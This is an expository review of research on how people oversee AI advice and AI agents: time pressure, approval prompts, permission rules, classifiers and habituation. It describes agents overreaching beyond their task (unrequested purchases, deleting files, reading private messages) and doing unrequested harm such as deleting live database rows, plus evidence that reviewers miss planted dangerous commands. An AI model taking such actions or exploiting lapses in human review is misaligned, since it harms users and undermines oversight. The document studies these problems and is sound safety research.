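When people saw the advice immediately, they accepted much more of the poor advice under the countdown (p = 0.008), but their scores barely fell. The software was usually right, so relying on it was a reasonable way to save time. About half of the poor advice was second-best, so accepting it was often a small mistake.

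An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. Acceptance of poor advice rose only from 51% to 56% under the countdown, a difference that could be due to chance. After a block with a countdown, people kept working quickly in the next block without one. If the same happens at work, reviewers may keep rushing after a busy period ends.

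In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that extra time made people better at spotting bad advice. They showed 47 people a program's predictions of whether students would pass a course and asked them to make their own. In 8 of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case, and with 67% when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree with any prediction. The estimate is imprecise, however. Each extra second raised the rate of disagreement with reversed predictions by somewhere between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

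Professionals seem to show a milder version of the same effect. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 experts, nearly all pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

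In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from a correct initial judgment to a wrong one. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The countdown did move estimates closer to the AI's, raising average reliance from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that the experts' average confidence barely differed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

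Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the mistakes worse but no more common. The average error in the misled judgments rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, but each condition had only 19 such judgments and the errors varied widely, so the rise could easily be chance. The 7% figure is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all judgments, so it understates how often experts gave way when wrong advice contradicted their correct answer. But it may overstate the AI's influence, because some experts would probably have changed their answers anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI to check.

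*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, estimated that the AI's figure carried a weight of 0.41 in the final answer without the countdown and 0.48 with it. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI's figure was 40%, that difference would move the final estimate by only about 1.4 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Some of the extra reliance under the countdown was sensible, because the countdown raised the average error of the experts' unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

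### Advice after a first answer

Someone who has already answered can save time by ignoring the AI's advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to give a first answer and how long they then had to consider an AI's suggestion, using tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People with less time for the final decision followed the AI less and were more likely to keep their first answer. The effect of hurrying the first stage depended on the task.

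A simple explanation for both patterns is that hurried people choose whichever answer is already available. In the drift-diffusion model, the decision would start closer to that answer, and a short deadline leaves little time for evidence to shift it. This may also help explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which dependence fell.

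Hurrying people's first look can make them rely more on AI advice, because it leaves them with a weaker answer of their own. Hurrying the final decision can have the opposite effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked if they belonged to the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of facial recognition software, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and had unlimited time to give a final answer. They changed 17.7% of their answers after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look.

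The software raised participants' accuracy from 65% to 79%, with the largest gain after the shortest looks. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% of its original level after 2-second looks and by 31% after 10-second looks. But it was wrong only twice at each time limit, and the difference between the limits was not statistically significant.

Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance in this experiment. Participants' final answers were 79% accurate, compared with 92.3% for the software alone. Even if they accepted all the software's mistakes, they must also have rejected at least 14% of its correct answers, which would account for more than three-fifths of their final errors. The participants were members of the public who couldn't look at the faces again, so a border officer with the passport in front of her might do better.

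### Slowing people down on purpose

If people accept bad advice because it saves effort, a designer can make them think before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. People had to give a first answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The software identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

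When the software was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. With the slower designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without the software found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the slower designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Overall accuracy did not improve, though. People found the right ingredient in 57% of all meals with the slower designs and 56% with immediate advice. These averages imply that when the advice was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the slower designs and 72% with immediate advice. The gap is uncertain, but it suggests that people who became better at rejecting bad advice also rejected more good advice.

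Participants rated the slower designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust and less desire to use the system, though those differences could be chance. Participants who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when it was wrong, so the designs people like may not be the ones that protect them from its mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most from the slower designs. The three designs didn't differ clearly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether a forced first answer works better than a simple wait. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 cases.

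In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles about treating aliens, requiring people under a countdown to answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced their acceptance of poor advice from 59% to 44%, but increased the time per puzzle from 41 seconds to 55. At those speeds, someone would treat 22 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 29, and earn about 17 points instead of 22. A hospital with a queue of patients might reasonably decide against requiring a first answer unless accepting bad advice was very harmful.

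A system could instead slow down only the people who tend to accept poor advice, by having them answer before they see any. In an exploratory analysis, participants with this tendency scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Others did about equally well either way, and were quicker when they saw the advice first. People's tendencies in the first half of the session predicted those in the second, so a system could learn whom to slow down.

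Experts may respond differently. *Who Goes First?* (2022) showed participants the AI's findings on X-rays either from the start or after they had made their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that this order made no difference to how long participants took. They also warn that experts who have already made their own diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI's.

Requiring people to give their own answer first can also backfire if they have too little time to produce a good one. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents and asked them to write an essay giving a reasoned decision. People who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. Writing an essay is different from accepting or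 overriding a recommendation, but a hurried reviewer may similarly lack the time to form a sound first answer.

In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried giving more time only when the program was likely to be wrong. One group had 25 seconds when the program's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same limits and also saw whether the program's confidence was high or low. The table shows accuracy overall and on cases where the program was wrong and its confidence was low.

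| | All cases | Program wrong, low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, always 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Advice, always 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Advice, time set by confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Advice, time set by confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time made almost no difference unless people also knew why they had it. Everyone who saw the program's confidence also had adjusted time limits, so the label "low" may explain most of the improvement. Even with both the label and the extra time, people did much worse on these cases than people who never saw the program's prediction.

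Adjusting people's time without explaining it may also have made them trust the program less. When the program was confident, they agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who always had 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending longer on the program's uncertain predictions made it seem worse than it was.

### When a quick stop is worth more than a correct verdict

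In all of these experiments, nothing gets worse while the person thinks. Suppose software controlling a hospital drug pump has just raised a patient's dose, and the new rate looks too high to a nurse. She can pause the pump and then check, or check while the drug keeps flowing.

Let p be the probability that the dose is dangerous, H the harm it would do before she finished checking, and S the cost of a short pause. If pausing prevents the harm, she should pause first whenever

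p × H > S

If H is 100 times S, pausing breaks even at a 1% chance of danger, so she can be almost certain that the dose is fine and still be right to pause.

The same reasoning can favour a rather inaccurate reviewer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 dose changes are dangerous. Each dangerous change does 100 units of harm if nobody pauses it, and each pause, including the check that follows, does 1 unit of harm. The nurse, judging at a glance, pauses 80% of the dangerous changes and 20% of the safe ones. A full check is always right but finishes only after the harm is done.

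| | Pause at a glance, then check | Full check first |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts that are correct | 80% | 100% |
| Dangerous doses stopped in time | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Safe doses paused | 196 of 980 | 0 of 980 |
| Cost of harm | 400 | 2,000 |
| Cost of pauses | 212 | 0 |
| Total cost | 612 | 2,000 |

Pausing every change automatically would cost 1,000 units, so her quick judgment is worth having even though about 92% of her pauses are unnecessary.

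Checking first would be better if interrupting the drug were itself risky and each pause did more than about 7.5 units of harm, or if the full check finished before about 30% of the harm from the drug was done. The nurse's 80% success rate is also an assumption, and she would need reliable cues and feedback to achieve it. After enough false alarms, she might start to ignore her own suspicions, or her colleagues might start to override her pauses.

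A hospital that took this approach would have to avoid treating every pause as a judgment that the software was wrong. If it trained the software on the pauses, most of them would teach the software to avoid safe doses. The hospital could instead record the verdict the nurse reached after checking.

This argument supports quick refusals much more than quick approvals. When an AI agent is waiting for permission to act, a slow answer usually only causes a delay, but a hasty approval may allow something that nobody can undo.

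## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

In one large experiment, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent appeared to request. In a smaller one, people supervising an AI assistant refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Neither experiment imposed a deadline, so both show how people respond to approval prompts when they aren't rushed. The results probably differ partly because bad actions were rare in the first experiment and common in the second.

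### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and had them work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

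Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI system that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

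About 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who click through prompts faster. The decline also explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. They may have already developed a habit of approving prompts in their own work.

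A tester can also read a prompt and still miss the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. This explanation is less likely for Anthropic's result, because the company describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous.

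The test environment may have made people more careless than usual. A tester might reasonably assume that a study's computer holds nothing valuable, while a developer whose own files are at risk has more to lose. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so we can't distinguish someone who never reads prompts from someone who reads most of them and missed this one. We can't tell how much haste contributed either, because Anthropic set no deadline and reports no decision times.

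The most important missing figure is how often the testers and the classifier blocked safe commands. A tester who refused 14% of all prompts at random would have caught as many dangerous commands as the average tester did, and a classifier that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have matched Anthropic's. Anthropic published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default for many customers, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. Still, the difference of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

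### An assistant that does more than it was told

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how people treated good requests as well as bad ones. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of sorting email and arranging a trip. The assistant tried to take 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreaches, meaning they went beyond the task. No real money or messages were at stake.

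The experiment compared three ways of giving permission. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through automatically and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven overreaches. The third group of 35 began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions that fell outside these categories ran automatically.

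The table shows how often people approved each overreach when they saw a prompt for it. People in the third group saw a prompt only if their own rule was "ask".

| Overreach | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
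| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who decided case by case allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required but 40.3% of the overreaches, so they must have been reading the prompts, although they spent only about 8 seconds on each.

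The 40.3% isn't an error rate, because some people may be glad of travel insurance that they didn't ask for. The phone call to the airport also raises the average considerably. People approved 32% of the other overreaches.

### Rules that decided nothing

In Yan's experiment, people with rules written in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who decided case by case (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). This is surprising, since people who write rules in advance can think about what they want before the assistant starts asking, which ought to protect them from hasty approvals.

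Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the assistant asked for approval whenever an action covered by one of them arose. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaches it asked about. Their "allow" rules let through another 15, and their "never" rules blocked 31.

The "ask" rules explain why writing rules helped so little, but not why people did worse with rules than without them. If participants had approved 40.3% of the overreaches they were asked about, as the first group did, about 80 would have gone through. Adding the 15 approved automatically gives 95 out of 245, or 39%, almost the same as the first group. The actual number was 148, or 60%, so people must have approved more of what they saw. Stricter people choosing "never" and seeing fewer prompts can't explain the difference, because the 60% counts every participant and every overreach.

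Yan's data can't show why the people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference.

Participants had answered questions about such actions before the day began. In 56 cases, a participant with rules was asked to approve an overreaching action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own. They approved 24. Some of these approvals may have been careless, and others may have been sensible changes of mind once people saw the details. The earlier answers were short replies to hypothetical questions, so they were not necessarily more carefully considered than the approvals.

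Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for private information, although "never" would have blocked two of the overreaches without interfering with the task. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the decision open was a reasonable response to uncertainty. But their protection then depended on how well they judged a later request for approval.

Two features of the study make the comparison less certain. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules. The gap was 25.0 points among the 94 participants assigned at random, so the extra recruits don't explain it, but only 16 of those 94 had written rules. The four categories were also very broad. Participants might have been more willing to commit to a narrower rule, such as one for messages to a particular person.

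### When bad actions are rare

Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreaches, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary ones. Research on visual search suggests that this difference matters, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this in 2005, and psychologists now call it the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in Wolfe's experiment missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the searches, but 30% of targets that appeared in one search out of a hundred. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

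People could miss rare targets more often because they become worse at recognising them, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people demanded (g = −1.80), but no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from other objects. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker.

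Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use to separate these two explanations, can be applied to approval prompts as well. Suppose that every action strikes a reviewer as more or less suspicious. Good actions average 0 on this scale and bad ones average 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 1. (A gap of 1.8 is roughly what the refusal rates in Yan's first group imply.) The reviewer refuses anything above a cutoff. To make as few mistakes as possible, she should set it at

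0.9 + ln(number of good actions per bad action) / 1.8

If approving a bad action is k times as harmful as refusing a good one, she should divide the number inside the logarithm by k.

| Situation | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 18 are bad | 74% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 is bad | 5% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 is bad, and missing one is 99 times as costly | 82% | 18% |

So a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve almost everything when bad actions are rare, even if she pays full attention. The last row shows what she should do if she takes into account the damage bad actions cause. Out of 1,000 commands, she would catch about 8 of the 10 bad ones, but she would also refuse about 180 of the 990 good ones, which few developers would put up with.

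Rarity alone could therefore explain a very low rate of blocking. If Anthropic's testers were as good at telling good actions from bad ones as Yan's first group, and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they should have refused only about 0.2% of safe ones. Anthropic says its users reject 3% of all permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, the gap on the suspicion scale would be only about 0.8, and they would have been worse at recognising danger as well as more reluctant to block it. Anthropic could check this by publishing how often the testers refused the ordinary prompts.

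Other evidence suggests rarity is not the whole explanation. Wolfe's participants still found 70% of targets when targets appeared in one of every hundred searches. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a larger effect from a baggage-screening game, in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even 27% is twice the testers' rate. People in these experiments also knew they were looking for something, whereas nobody had told the testers to watch for dangerous commands.

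Yan's own results also don't show that seeing more bad actions makes people stricter. Overreaches made up 39% of the prompts for people asked to approve every action and 70% for people whose prompts a model had selected, yet the second group refused slightly fewer of the overreaches. The test is weak, because bad actions were common in both groups and each person saw no more than 18 prompts.

Lapses in attention may matter as much as the share of bad actions. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. That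 fits the decline among Anthropic's testers, although people reported their own lapses and the experiment did not control when their minds wandered.

The two approval experiments differed in many other ways. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, while Anthropic's testers had signed up to code, so each prompt interrupted their main work. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language instead of commands. Yan's preliminary questions had also mentioned several of the overreaches, including reading private messages, which may have put participants on guard. Any of these differences could account for a large part of the gap between 14% and 60%.

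More time might not help much if rarity is the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. People then got better at finding rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays reduced the effect. Across the experiments they combined, time limits made no clear difference, though tasks with strict limits tended to be easier in other respects.

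An employer could copy the successful method by occasionally planting harmless prompts that look dangerous and immediately telling developers whether they caught them. Feedback during ordinary work may instead make developers more likely to miss dangerous prompts. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. A developer gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and nothing goes wrong.

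### What the prompt shows

A careful reviewer also needs the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four interfaces for approving an agent's actions. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface, each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions, and some of these could be recognized only from the agent's earlier actions.

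The conventional prompt gave a short description of the next action. The second interface added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence in a sentence above the buttons. It didn't state whether that consequence broke the instructions.

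| Interface | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the first interface and the third, approvals of bad requests fell by 22.5 points. The median decision took 22 seconds longer, and the extra time was useful because people had more to read.

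It is less clear whether stating the combined consequence helped. After adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about 5 seconds faster, a small but probably real difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either interface, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

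People who saw more information refused slightly more good requests too. But the gap between good and bad requests on the suspicion scale grew from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the combined consequence, so they weren't just refusing more of everything.

Those gains might shrink in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are bad. Reading 100 requests a day at these speeds would take about 55 minutes with the combined consequence and 27 with the short description. If only one of the 100 were bad and people kept refusing at the same rates, those shown the combined consequence would have a 76% chance of stopping it and would also refuse 14 good requests. They probably wouldn't stay this careful for long. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and call for experiments that vary the rate of violations.

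### Learning permissions from past decisions

If people can't review every request carefully, a system could learn what they usually allow and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this with 205 people in the United States. Each imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data, such as whether it could give their passport details to a travel booking service. They could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or always refuse.

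Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these choices from a person's earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When the researchers kept only the highest-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so people would still have to decide the rest.

The test included only "always" and "never" answers. It left out cases in which people asked the assistant to check with them next time, which made up more than half of the total and are probably harder to predict. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 69% were "always", so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. The model was right slightly less often, 66.9% of the time, when it had no record of a person's past decisions. Its main advantage over such a program is that it often predicted refusals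 correctly, but it would still have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had said "never".

An accurate prediction can also reproduce the person's mistake. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognised the task didn't need it, they shared it 38% of the time. A model that predicts these answers perfectly would share the same unnecessary data, more quickly and without giving anyone a chance to notice.

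The danger is greater if a system learns from everyday clicks, which Salerno and colleagues warn against treating as lasting preferences. Wu and colleagues' participants knew they were setting permissions for the future and had just answered questions about privacy. By contrast, in Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time.

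Consistent decisions can still be unreliable. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of participants either allowed or refused every request about entertainment, and about as many did so for smart home devices. Such people are easy to predict, but so is a developer who approves everything without reading. A model trained on her decisions would be most confident when it was copying her automatic approvals. A program that predicted "approve" for all of Anthropic's planted commands would have matched the testers' decisions 86% of the time, about as often as Wu and colleagues' model matched its users', and would have let every dangerous command through.

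Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem because it judges the action instead of predicting whether the user would approve it, though it may misjudge what the user wanted. Yan suggests using past approvals more cautiously. After a user has approved several messages to the same recipient, the system could ask her to confirm a rule for that recipient alone. She would then know that she was deciding about future messages, although she could also approve the rule without reading it.

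## How people supervise AI agents in everyday use

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. They may well do so, but most of the requests are harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Better evidence about everyday oversight comes from what people refuse, how long they take to decide, and what goes wrong afterwards.

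### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% by August, so refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved. The people answering prompts had probably changed too, since the March report introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user's approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to disagree with the agent. But the gap between 39% and 3% is a poor measure of attention, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, while a request to run a test usually has only one sensible answer.

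Many commands run without asking the user for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

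The 97% figure therefore describes only the prompts that people still see. A developer who gets tired of prompts and lets the agent run any Python program without asking has made one quick decision that covers thousands of later actions. If that decision was careless, it matters far more than a careless answer to a single prompt.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is bad. The table shows how four reviewers would handle 1,000 commands.

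| Reviewer | Chance of refusing the bad command | Good commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Careful but fussy | 100% | 29 | 97.0% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 3% | About 30 | 97.0% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The fussy reviewer always catches the bad command and the random one almost never does, yet they have the same approval rate. The perfect reviewer's approval rate is only a tenth of a percentage point lower than that of the reviewer who approves everything.

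A reviewer's approval rate limits the share of bad commands she can catch. If a share b of commands is bad and she refuses a share r, she catches at most r/b of the bad ones. When r is 3%, this limit matters only if more than 3% of commands are bad. If 10% were bad, at least 70% of the bad ones would get through. The true share of bad commands is probably much lower. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's public API, its interface for developers, appeared irreversible, and most of those were presumably fine.

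Anthropic's classifier shows that a reviewer can approve most actions and still review them well. In tests on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it approves ordinary actions more often than users do. It also blocked far more of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers than the testers did.

Planted commands are the most direct test of attention. Decision times can also help. A 120-word script takes about half a minute to read, so a developer who approves it after two seconds can't have read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been doing something else. Refusal rates for different kinds of command would be useful too. If users refuse commands that delete files no more often than commands that list them, they are probably not paying attention to what the commands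 do. Anthropic could publish those rates without running another experiment.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest several measures of this kind, such as whether people take longer over complicated requests and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They also warn that tracking these measures is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. For example, a developer who knows that her employer records her decision times can wait ten seconds before clicking.

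### How people dismissed browser warnings

Researchers have had this sort of data on browser warnings for over a decade. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in ordinary browsing. Some warned of sites that spread malicious software (malware) or stole passwords (phishing). Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity.

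Firefox users dismissed 7% of malware warnings, 9% of phishing warnings and 33% of SSL warnings. For Chrome users, the rates were 23%, 18% and 70%. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, while SSL warnings often resulted from a harmless mistake in how a site was set up. People seem to have heeded the warnings that deserved it, at least roughly. Permission prompts are more like SSL warnings, since most of them interrupt something harmless.

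Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. She dismisses one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), though she behaves the same way in both. A "don't ask again" button likewise lowers an agent's approval rate by removing later approvals from the count.

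Chrome's SSL warnings gave one of three main reasons, all concerning the site's certificate, a digital document that vouches for its identity.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of SSL warnings | Dismissed | Time for about half of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

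People dismissed the most common warning most often and fastest, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of fatigue. Of all the people who dismissed an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the site decided within 3.5 seconds. Fatigue is plausible, but some people may have seen the same warning before on a familiar site, such as the settings page of an office printer, and known that the site was safe. Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to sites with warnings.

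Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from bypassing warnings. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to. If so, following each permission prompt with "Are you sure?" would mostly waste time.

The browser data are another reason to suspect that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would be at work. People dismissed fewer warnings in everyday browsing than in earlier laboratory studies, although the warnings had also changed. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

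### Interrupting instead of approving

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupt 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupt about 9%.

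Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have changed how they do it. That is reasonable, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance, because someone who approves each action can refuse it and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

An AI model classified the reasons for interrupting. In 32% of cases the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user just wanted to take over or had already got enough help. These categories don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

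Interrupting an agent also works only if the harm happens slowly enough for someone to stop it. A developer who sees her agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But a command that deletes shared branches may finish before she has read it, so she would have to refuse it before it runs.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions in which users reviewed the agent's actions with sessions in which the classifier did. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent did and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

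Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

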